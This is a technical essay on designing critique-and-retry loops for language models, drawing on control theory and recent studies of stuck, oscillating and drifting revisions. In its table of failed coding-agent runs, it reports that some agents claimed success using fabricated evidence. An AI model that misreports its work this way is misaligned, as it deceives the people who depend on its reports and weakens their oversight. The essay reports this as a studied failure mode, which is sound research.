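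The comparison with a saturated heater holds only in part, because better feedback raised the level at which accuracy flattened. When Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, it solved about 14 of the 30 AIME problems. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, it solved 22. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) reports a similar effect for GPT-4, whose repaired programs passed their tests 33% of the time when the model explained its own bugs and 53% of the time when a human programmer explained them. When a loop's accuracy flattens, it is therefore worth trying a critic that adds new information, rather than repeating the same criticism, before concluding that the reviser has reached its limit.

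The plateau also depends on the reviser. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the rounds, while the other models leveled off early. The models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but faulty logic tended to remain.

### Programs that come back unchanged

A loop is most clearly stuck when the reviser keeps returning the same wrong output. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens in programming. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote five initial programs per task, then had up to ten attempts to repair those that failed. In one condition the model saw only the critique of its current program, and in the other it saw the full history of its attempts.

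The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the fraction of tests passed. Among runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program in all ten attempts when the model saw only the critique. The share was about 49% when the model saw the full history.

The 38% figure shows that a reviser can get stuck without a long history. The extra 11 points suggest that history makes repetition more likely, though the two percentages cover different sets of failed runs. Full history did not raise the share of programs that recovered overall, and it lowered that share by 7.5 points on the APPS benchmark's competition-level problems, the hardest in the study.

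The strongest predictor of recovery was the task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other four first programs for the same task had passed. The number of tests the failed program passed at the start was a much weaker predictor. This suggests that in many successful repairs, the model could also have got the program right by starting over. When all five first programs fail, neither repairing nor starting over is likely to help much, and the reviser probably needs new information or a stronger model.

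### How a wrong draft affects the next one

A critique-and-retry loop accumulates text, rather than a number as in the heater example, and the reviser reads all of it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wrong draft in the prompt makes the next answer worse. They gave eleven models problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted the problems first without any drafts, then again with one or two wrong drafts and an instruction to check each one before writing a new solution.

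The drafts came from strong open models. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and sampled 16 answers per problem. Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems. The contrast between two of the models on ten AIME 2024 problems is striking:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
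| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

After seeing one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83 right answers out of 160 to 28, while GPT-5 fell from 142 to 141. But on problems from two 2025 competitions, AIME and HMMT, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by about six points. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured for each reviser, and a result from a small open model is a poor guide to a frontier model.

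Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the drafts. The player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. Models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they started with an empty context. They were reusing parts of its structure even when they didn't copy its answer.

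Accuracy still dropped substantially on every benchmark except a general-knowledge test when the prompt labeled the draft incorrect and warned against copying it. Among answers where the model had itself correctly rejected the draft, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft.

These results matter because most loops give the reviser this kind of prompt, containing a rejected draft and a note about what is wrong with it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers improved.

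Three remedies helped, none of them completely:

- **Rewriting the draft.** The model first improves the draft and then solves the problem with the improved version. The results were mixed, probably because the wrong draft also influences the rewrite.
- **Filtering the draft.** The model writes a general strategy before it sees the draft, then uses the strategy to pick out the steps worth keeping. On GPQA, this brought GPT-OSS-20B from 16.9% back up to 43.7%, against 47.0% with no draft.
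- **Training.** Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. On the AIME 2024 problems its accuracy with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but on three other sets of competition problems it gained only two to seven points. The trained model also made less use of drafts that were correct.

Rewriting and filtering at least double the compute needed for a round. On some problems, filtering gave better results than an empty context, but part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning the model does in the strategy step.

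### Repairing the wrong problem

Besides accumulating text, an agent that works on a computer builds files and settings on top of its early assumptions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the step at which the failure first became visible.

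The decisive error typically came at step 7, the point of no return around step 12, and the first visible sign around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of failed runs, was a false assumption the agent had not checked. In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder but got the message that the program "sudo" was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission, built the folder elsewhere, and carefully set up the access rules there.

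After the point of no return, the agents behaved as follows:

| Behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

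Repairing the wrong problem is especially wasteful because each repair looks reasonable given the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more repair attempts are unlikely to help once an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. The table includes only failed runs, so it can't establish this on its own, but their comparison with successful runs is better evidence. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Of the successful runs, 92% responded to an error signal before it was too late, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Easier errors may take less time to fix, but a repair that has run much longer than usual is still a good reason to question the diagnosis.

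The critic can help here by asking what evidence supports the diagnosis. In the folder example, one command would have shown whether the agent could write to the original location. (Some obstacles are real and the agent can't remove them, which calls for a rule about when to stop or hand over.)

### Where the comparison with windup fails

In the heated room, each step above 20 °C adds a negative number to the stored error, which eventually brings it back to where it should be. Text in a prompt does not cancel in this way. A note that attempt three was wrong does not remove attempt three from the prompt, so the reviser reads both.

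*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured how much influence such text keeps. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman compared the probability the model then assigned to the wrong answer with the probability it assigned in a clean conversation. The test covered 14 combinations of seven open models and two question sets. The table shows the number of combinations in which each remedy restored the model's original behavior.

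| Remedy | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Replace the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuild the facts of the task | 12 of 14 |
| Delete the conversation | 14 of 14 |

Some models came close to the strict standard for "restored" without meeting it. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 10% in a clean conversation, 93% under pressure, and 11% after the request to ignore it. On the other set, the probability rose from 8% to 97% and then fell only to 34%. In five badly affected combinations, Shnaidman reduced the excess probability from 46 points to 41 by removing the most insistent message, to 28 by removing the two most insistent, and to nearly zero only by removing all of them.

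A critic's false objection may persist in a loop in a similar way, although a critic usually gives reasons, whereas the simulated user mostly insisted. The conversations also contained the model's own earlier wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to agree with itself. A loop has both problems because its history contains rejected drafts as well as criticism.

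New evidence can outweigh old text that stays in the conversation. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added a block of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. That evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so 93% is an upper limit on what a real loop could achieve. The contrast with *Contextual Drag* is still useful because evidence about the right answer gives the reviser something to replace a draft with, which labelling the draft wrong does not.

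The symptoms differ too. Windup causes overshoot because the controller keeps correcting after the output has reached its target. These experiments instead found repeated answers and new drafts that resembled the old ones, so those are the signs to look for in a loop's logs. None found a reviser that stored up criticism and then suddenly made far too large a correction.

### What to carry into the next attempt

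A designer can start the reviser afresh, give it a filtered summary, or give it the full history.

| What the reviser gets | What it gains | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | Freedom from the failed drafts | Correct work, test results and knowledge of what failed |
| A filtered summary | Checked facts and reasons for past failures | Details that the summary leaves out, and possibly a wrong diagnosis that it keeps |
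| The full history | All the information | Pull toward old errors, and a longer prompt |

In theory, a history of failed attempts should help, but only if it shows where they went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) points out that ruling out one failed line of reasoning barely narrows the search, while finding its first wrong step can narrow it a lot. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four options each, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible paths is right. Learning that a path failed removes only that path, but learning that its first error was at step 3 removes all 16,384 paths that begin with the same three choices. A reviser that could always find the first error would need at most 30 failures, because each of the ten steps has only three wrong options.

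An entry in the reviser's memory can save thousands of attempts if the diagnosis is right, but a wrong diagnosis can make the problem unsolvable. If the error was at step 3 but the reviewer blames step 2, the reviewer rules out the correct option at step 2, and every later attempt that respects this conclusion will fail. Reflexion's limit of one to three lessons works like a cap on the sum, but a false lesson can still be among those kept.

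Keeping the full history also gives the reviser much more text to process. If each draft and its critique total 2,000 words, a reviser making ten attempts processes 90,000 words of history, compared with 18,000 if it sees only the latest draft and critique. The extra text can affect the reasoning even if it is irrelevant to the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models produce shorter reasoning when their prompts contain additional material, and that asking them to think harder does not fix this. Models also gave higher confidence scores to the same reasoning when that material was present.

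A fresh start removes the influence of old drafts but doesn't supply the right answer. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with picture puzzles. It took cases where a model had identified a conflict between its wrong answer and the evidence, and had the model continue with or without its earlier reasoning. Both versions kept the puzzle and a short standard note about the evidence and the conflict.

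| Model | Cases | Kept the wrong answer, with earlier reasoning | Kept it, without | Reached the right answer, with earlier reasoning | Reached it, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 60 | 56.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 44 | 47.7% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models drop wrong answers much more often, but they usually replaced them with other wrong answers. One model gained five right answers and the other gained two, which could be chance. When a model already had the right answer, removing its reasoning led to more errors, much as resetting a steady heater let the room cool.

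A loop can instead reset one part of its memory and keep another. *Dr-DCI* (2026) does this with an agent that answers questions by searching a large collection of documents. In 49 cases the agent had low confidence and gave up for lack of evidence. A new attempt kept the documents it had gathered but cleared its reasoning, and it got 17 of the 49 right, though any second attempt might have solved some of these. The reset was limited to these cases because they had no right answer that a reset could change. Another 127 low-confidence cases already included 27 right answers, and a pilot test showed that resetting indiscriminately could turn right answers wrong.

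A coding agent's mistakes can remain in its files after the conversation is cleared. If the agent in the folder example started a new conversation on the same machine, it would find a neatly configured folder in the wrong place and might assume it belonged there. Clearing the reasoning is enough when the stored work is sound, as with a set of retrieved documents, but if a false assumption has shaped that work, the loop also has to restore the files.

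The evidence favors a filtered summary as the default for long tasks, and a fresh start for short answers and for revisers that are stuck. The summary should contain the original task, the best version so far, the results of external checks, and a short list of failed approaches with the evidence for each failure. It should leave out the reasoning behind rejected drafts and mark any unchecked diagnosis as a guess. The summarizer should preferably make a plan before reading the failed attempts, since that seemed to make filtering more reliable than rewriting in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

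Some of the record of failed attempts can stay out of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues had their models generate 25 answers per round and discarded any final answer that had already failed. This raised accuracy, though on multiple-choice questions part of the gain comes from eliminating options. Their prompts still contained the old answers, but the code running the loop could store them separately and reject repeats without showing them to the reviser. This works for short answers and identical programs, but it misses a program that makes the same mistake in different code.

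Designers can borrow from conditional integration by adding an attempt to the history only if it provided new information. Repeating the same program with the same test failure only makes the history longer. A rough counterpart to back-calculation would be to compare the changes the critic requested with those the reviser made, and to shorten the history when they repeatedly differ. There is little direct evidence for either rule yet.

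A team can test the choice on its own tasks by copying the loop's state after a failed round and continuing from it three times, once with each kind of memory. The test should include outputs that were already right, because a loop without an answer key will sometimes send those back too. The paired audit then gives a correction rate and a corruption rate for each option. A team would need several hundred failed outputs, rather than 60, to distinguish reliably between correction rates of 10% and 18%, the difference Guo and colleagues saw with Qwen 3.7 Plus.

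## Recognising outputs that settle, flip back and forth or drift away

Over many rounds, a loop's outputs may settle on one version, keep returning to earlier versions, or drift further from the task. Returning to earlier versions is the hardest pattern to interpret because several unrelated faults cause it. Control theory explains two of these faults in detail, late measurement and on-off switching.

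### Criticism that arrives late

In the word-count example, a critic that was one draft behind lowered the upper limit on the gain k from 2 to 1. Something similar can happen when a reviewer comments on a patch that the author has already changed. The limit follows from the rule for the late count. If eₙ is the error after n rounds, then

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − keₙ₋₁.

To see when such errors shrink, try a solution in which each round multiplies the error by the same number z, so that eₙ = zⁿ. Substituting this and dividing by zⁿ⁻¹ gives

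z² − z + k = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2.

For k up to ¼, both roots lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades gradually. Above ¼, the roots are a pair of complex numbers, so the error swings back and forth across zero. The two roots have the same size and their product is k, so each has size √k. The swings shrink only if √k is below 1, which gives the limit k = 1.

The table shows the errors, in words, for loops that all start with two drafts 100 words short.

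| Draft | Current count, k = 0.8 | Late count, k = 0.8 | Late count, k = 1 | Late count, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 4 | −60 | −100 | −140 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −76 | −100 | −116 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −28 | 0 | 52 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 100 | 191.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 100 | 128.8 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0 | −100.6 |

If the critic's word count is one draft late and k = 1, draft 3 has exactly the right length. But the critic then reports the shortfall of draft 2, so the reviser adds another 100 words.

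The timing of the swings helps to identify a delay. With a one-round delay, a full swing takes six rounds at k = 1 and more than four at any gain. When a loop overcorrects using current counts, the error changes sign every round. If a log shows the output alternating between two versions every round, a one-round delay is unlikely to be the cause.

The simplest remedy is to discard comments on versions that no longer exist, or to make the reviser wait for the critic. If late comments are unavoidable, smaller corrections help, and a gain of ¼ or less prevents the swings.

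### On-off switching

A basic thermostat runs its heater at full power or not at all. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, and the heater runs whenever the room is below 20 °C. Starting from 17 °C, the temperature goes to 18, 19, 20, 19, 20, 19 and so on. The swing never dies out, because the heater responds as strongly to a small error as to a large one. Engineers call a self-sustaining swing like this a limit cycle.

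Hysteresis means using one threshold to start and another to stop. If the heater starts at 18 °C and stops at 22 °C, it switches every four steps instead of every step, but the temperature now swings by four degrees. The cycle continues because the room keeps losing heat. A document doesn't change unless someone revises it, so hysteresis can end a revision cycle completely.

Suppose a reviser can only add or cut about 80 words at a time, and the critic calls anything under 1,000 words too short and anything over it too long. A draft of 960 words becomes 1,040, then 960 again, without end. If the loop instead starts revising only when the count is more than 50 words off 1,000, and stops once it is within 40, a draft of 800 words goes to 880 and then 960, where the loop stops.

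The stopping range, from 960 to 1,040 words, has to be at least as wide as the change in length from one revision, or a revision can take the draft from one side of the range to the other. The gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds keeps measurement noise from restarting the loop. If the count can be wrong by five words either way, a draft that measured 40 words off target when the loop stopped may later measure 50 words off, which is still not enough to restart it.

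Many critics return only pass or fail, so their loops act as on-off controllers. A designer whose critic gives scores could accept a draft at 8 out of 10 and reopen it only if a later score falls below 7. The gap between the two thresholds should reflect how much the critic's scores vary on an unchanged draft.

### Paraphrases that return every second round

Language models can also fall into a cycle without a critic. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw only the latest version. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and three of Qwen2.5. The main tests used 1,000 English sentences and, for four of the models, 400 Chinese ones.

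The researchers measured the distance between two versions by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Versions two rounds apart were more alike than neighboring ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini's seventh and ninth versions of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster call it a "safeguard" that keeps the majority from "dominating" the minority, while the eighth calls it a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority.

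Wang and colleagues measured the cycle as one minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The evidence for a cycle is that neighboring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart did. A high score alone doesn't establish a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would score 1.

A paraphrase of a paraphrase can be the original, so the earlier wording is always a permitted answer. The prompt also calls for new wording, so a model that strongly favors two versions will tend to alternate between them. In a further experiment, the new version had to differ from both of the last two, and the cycle lengthened to three rounds, which fits this explanation.

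Wang and colleagues expected the same pattern in other invertible tasks, where the input can be reconstructed from the output. They tested paragraphs and measured scores of 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style, and 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. The style and translation tasks alternate between two instructions, and this design alone causes some return every second round. Polishing is the closest of these tasks to a critique-and-retry loop.

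Several changes weakened the cycle, but none removed it cleanly:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The last three changes affected 5% of the text after each round. Choosing at random among several candidate paraphrases also weakened the cycle, with little loss of meaning. Making the model's word choice more random did not eliminate the cycle. Alternating among four prompts or four models did not eliminate it either, so changing the reviser halfway through a loop is not a reliable way to stop it.

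### Permission to leave a text alone

A retry loop can let the model leave the text unchanged, whereas a paraphrasing prompt requires changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts for ten rounds. The prompt told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal, which works like a deadband. All 50 abstracts settled within a few rounds. With randomness turned off, the average change fell from 5.9% of the text in the first round to 0.03% in the last.

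GPT-5.5 is much newer than the models in the paraphrasing study, so the prompt may not fully explain the result. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) compares prompts within one model, GPT-5.1, which rewrote 230 Java files for readability over five rounds. Under a general prompt, the share of lines left unchanged rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. When the prompt stressed the naming of variables and functions, GPT-5.1 kept renaming them. Renaming affected an average of about 20% of lines per round, compared with 5% under the general prompt.

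Each request was independent, so the model had no record of the names it had already tried. A prompt that mentions the same fault every round may also imply that the fault is still there. This is a good reason to generate each round's instructions from the critic's current findings, and to skip the revision if there are none.

No theorem guarantees that a critique-and-retry loop will settle. One way to prove that it does would be to show that each round brings any two drafts closer together by at least some fixed proportion. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that nobody has shown this for language models, whose outputs also vary from call to call.

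### Classifying loops by meaning

Edit distance can't tell a change of wording from a change of meaning. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, instead turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares embeddings on a scale calibrated to human judgments of similarity. A cluster is a stretch of consecutive outputs that resemble their neighbors and stay near a common center, with at most two exceptions in a row. Tacheny then defines three kinds of behavior:

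- A contractive loop eventually stays in one cluster.
- An oscillatory loop keeps moving among a fixed set of clusters.
- An exploratory loop never finds a stable cluster.

The small experiment used one eight-billion-parameter model, one starting sentence about the power of music to connect people, and two prompts, with 50 rounds for each. Asking the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning produced contractive behavior. Asking it to summarize the text and then negate its main idea produced exploratory behavior, with no clusters at any of the three settings tested. Tacheny reports no oscillatory loop.

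The printed outputs suggest that the negation loop was in fact oscillating. Its last six outputs alternate between describing reality as orderly and describing it as chaotic. Under Tacheny's rule, only outputs that resemble their neighbors can form a cluster, so a loop that reverses its claim every round forms no clusters, even if every second output is nearly the same. Comparing outputs two rounds apart could have detected the pattern.

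Peitek and colleagues give a simple example of the same problem. If the second revision exactly reverses the first, the final version is identical to the original, but each revision looks like a real change on its own. They therefore compared every version with all earlier ones. A prompt that stressed comments made similarity scores alternate for some of the files they had stripped of comments or meaningful names, even as the amount of change per round fell.

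### Four causes of the same pattern

If a log shows the output alternating between versions A and B, there are at least four possible causes besides overcorrection and on-off switching, and each requires a different experiment.

An output may flip back and forth when two criteria conflict. For example, if a summary must stay under 500 words and cover twelve topics, the reviser may alternate between a short version that omits topics and a complete one that is too long. Recording the verdict on each criterion separately makes this visible, because the two verdicts swap each time the reviser switches versions.

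However, a revision can fix one thing and break another even when the requirements are compatible. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) describes a program that had to find valid solutions to five problems. One revision repaired two cases and broke a third. The next repaired the broken case and the last remaining one, so the program passed all five, but a further revision broke another case. Since one version passed everything, the requirements didn't conflict, and the reviser had failed to preserve what worked.

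A critic may also fail to account for its earlier requests, asking for more examples in one round and a shorter text in the next without weighing one against the other. To test for this, a designer can show the critic versions A and B side by side several times, in random order and without the history. If the critic consistently prefers one version, the loop should keep it. If each wins about half the time, the critic's preferences don't justify another revision of either.

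A third possibility is a transformation that undoes itself when repeated, as in the paraphrasing study. To test for this, the designer can remove the critic and run the reviser with only a neutral instruction to rewrite the text. If the outputs still alternate, the critic isn't needed to explain the alternation.

Finally, the reviser may be sampling at random from a few likely answers and sometimes repeating an earlier one. Randomness also makes all of these experiments harder to interpret. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on its own output for 30 steps. Two runs of the same prompt that differed only in random sampling ended in different groups of similar outputs about 35% of the time. So if the flipping stops in a single run after a designer changes the critic, that is weak evidence that the change worked.

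### A test for chance returns

The test is to count how often the loop returns to the answer of two rounds ago, and compare this with the rate that independent draws would produce. Suppose a reviser gives answer A in 50% of rounds, B in 30% and C in 20%. If every round were an independent draw, the answer would match the one from two rounds earlier in

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of rounds.

This figure includes runs of the same answer, which a settled loop would also produce. It is better to look only at rounds that follow a change. The chance of leaving an answer and coming straight back to it is

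0.5² × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.2² × 0.8 = 22%.

A change happens 62% of the time, so independent draws would return immediately after 0.22/0.62, or about 35%, of changes.

Suppose one change is chosen at random from each of 100 separate runs. Chance alone would produce about 35 returns, and usually between 26 and 45. Random resampling is therefore enough to explain 38 returns, but 80 would mean that something is pulling the loop back to its earlier answer, and the experiments above can help to find it. Only one change is used per run because changes from the same run overlap, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

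The shares of A, B and C must come from the same task and the same stage of the loop. With only two possible answers, independent draws return to the previous answer after 50% of changes, so a designer who used the 35% figure there would wrongly detect a cycle. Average accuracy cannot replace this test, because it can stay level while some runs flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

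*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) compared a language model with a standard method that replaces random parts of a program. In each run, the model altered a small program 300 times, without a critic. The random method produced about 270 different programs per run, so the programming language left plenty of room for new ones, but 71% of the model's runs produced fewer than 100. In one run, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

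Longer texts rarely match exactly, so they need a measure of distance. The average distance between versions one, two and three rounds apart is often enough to distinguish the patterns. The figures here are invented:

| Pattern | One round apart | Two rounds apart | Three rounds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two-round cycle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Three-round cycle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
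| Independent draws | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Steady drift | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

It is best to leave out the first few rounds, when most loops are still making large changes. Detecting longer cycles, such as the six-round swing caused by delay, requires comparing outputs from rounds that are further apart.

### When bounded text diverges

Divergence in a text loop can mean drift from the task, growing length or cost, or falling quality, and a loop can have one of these problems without the others. It can't mean an error that grows forever, because every model has a maximum output length. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) measures some of these problems separately, tracking how far the text has moved from the original, how much it has grown, and how much it changes from turn to turn.

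Drift is easy to miss when each step is small. Wu and colleagues count an abstract as settled after two successive changes of less than 2% of the text, if the word count also stays nearly constant. Their abstracts did nearly stop changing, but a text of steady length that changed by 1.9% every round would also meet this test. If those changes fell in random places, they would replace about 62% of the text over 50 rounds. A loop should therefore compare its output with the original task as well as with the previous version.

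Tacheny's contractive loop drifted in this way. The instruction was to preserve the meaning exactly, and consecutive versions stayed very similar. But the sentence grew from 11 words to 27, a claim about shared emotional experience appeared, and "generations" became "time zones".

A loop's output can also keep the same main themes while the details never settle. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's replies. Each model tested its drafts in conversations and decided when to stop. Both Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. When Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, the core values in the prompts, such as honesty and clarity, persisted, but the words expressing them kept changing.

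Steady growth is easier to detect, though it too can look harmless in any single round. A text that grows by 5% per round is more than four times as long after 30 rounds. Growth may also stop by itself, as in the Java experiment, where the average file grew from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73 and then nearly levelled off. The model had also removed many comments, so a maintainer who relied on them might not want the version it settled on.

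Detecting a fall in quality takes a judge outside the loop or an external check, applied to early versions as well as late ones, because distance and length don't measure quality. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) uses tasks that are easy to check, such as reaching an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, and tracks the remaining error separately from how often outputs repeat. A loop whose error stays constant may be returning the same draft every time or alternating between two equally bad ones, and only the record of repetition can show which.

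### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late criticism | Swings lasting several rounds, with comments on old versions | Discard outdated comments, or make smaller corrections |
| On-off switching | Small crossings of a threshold trigger large revisions | Widen the thresholds and separate starting from stopping |
| Conflicting criteria | Each version passes the test the other fails | Rank the criteria, or relax one of them |
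| Forgetful critic | Comments reverse earlier requests | Record settled decisions and show them to the critic |
| Self-undoing transformation | The cycle continues without a critic | Allow "no change", and revise only for a specific fault |
| Random resampling | Returns are no more common than chance predicts | Keep the current version unless a new one is clearly better |
| Drift | Distance from the original keeps growing | Restate the task each round and check against it |
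| Growing length | Each version is longer than the last | Set a length limit and require cuts to offset additions |

Ranking the requirements must make clear which one to relax when they conflict. For the summary, the rule could be to stay within 500 words and cover the most important topics first. If both requirements are essential and no version can meet them, a person has to change the brief.

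A record of settled decisions should include the reason for each one, such as "keep the second example because readers misunderstood the rule without it". The critic can then reopen a decision if it has new evidence, but not just because the draft is a little long. If the critic could never reopen decisions, an early mistake would become permanent.

The best remedy also depends on whether the loop is meant to produce variety. Wang and colleagues wanted diverse paraphrases, so disturbing the text by swapping words made sense as an experiment. A loop meant to finish a document gains nothing from such disturbances. If it alternates between two versions that an outside judge rates as equally good, the designer can choose one and stop the loop.

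## Testing the loop against what its model leaves out

The remedies so far depend on a simplified description of the loop, such as a gain and a delay, or a correction rate and a corruption rate. Control engineers call the behavior that such a description leaves out of the controlled system "unmodelled dynamics". In the early 1980s they found that these dynamics could destabilize even controllers with proofs of stability.

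### The Rohrs counterexamples

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, so its designer doesn't need to know exactly how the plant behaves. By the late 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed the designer knew some facts about the plant's structure, including how sharply its response falls off for fast signals.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated plants that broke this assumption. Their simplified plant responds to a change over about one second. The fuller version adds a well-damped response about fifteen times faster, which a designer might reasonably ignore.

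We can use their numbers to work out how the fast part affects a fixed controller. Suppose the controller subtracts g times the output from its input to the plant. With the simplified plant, the loop is stable for every positive g, but with the fuller plant it becomes unstable once g passes about 17. (The fuller loop's behavior depends on the roots of s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458g, and all solutions die out only if 31 × 259 is larger than 229 + 458g.) In the simulations g started at 0.65, so a fixed controller could have used a value about 26 times larger before the loop became unstable.

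The adaptive controller adjusted g as it ran. Its rule changes each gain at a rate proportional to the output error times the signal that the gain multiplies. If a vibration enters the plant's output, it appears in both the error and that signal, as a sin(ωt + φ) and b sin ωt. Their product averages ½ab cos φ, which is zero only if the two are a quarter of a cycle apart. Otherwise the gain drifts steadily in one direction for as long as the vibration lasts, much as the stored error grew in the heater example.

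In one simulation, the target was constant and the disturbance was a modest vibration. The output seemed to settle while the gain kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds the loop became unstable. Weaker disturbances only delayed the instability. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance quadrupled the time.

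A target signal that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second destabilized the loop much faster, within twenty seconds, but a similar one at half the frequency did not. At 16.1 radians per second, the fuller plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error.

In the 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that these controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985, they accepted such controllers when the designer had a "safety net", such as a known stable controller to switch to.

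### The reply from adaptive control

In a commentary that the journal printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control engineer Karl Johan Åström argued that the instability came from too little information. With a constant target, the data determine only one number about the plant, but the controller was adjusting two gains. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller along this line of pairs until it reaches an unstable one.

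Åström's remedy was to vary the target enough to determine both gains, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. If the normal target doesn't vary enough, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that persistent excitation was not sufficient, because it also had to be strong enough and at low enough frequencies.

Other researchers changed the adaptation rule itself. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) says a robust adaptive controller should keep all signals bounded and the errors proportional to the size of the disturbances and unmodelled effects. One method, projection, confines the gains to a fixed range. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove robustness for linear plants whose internal state the controller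 can measure. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the theory was founded in the early 1980s.

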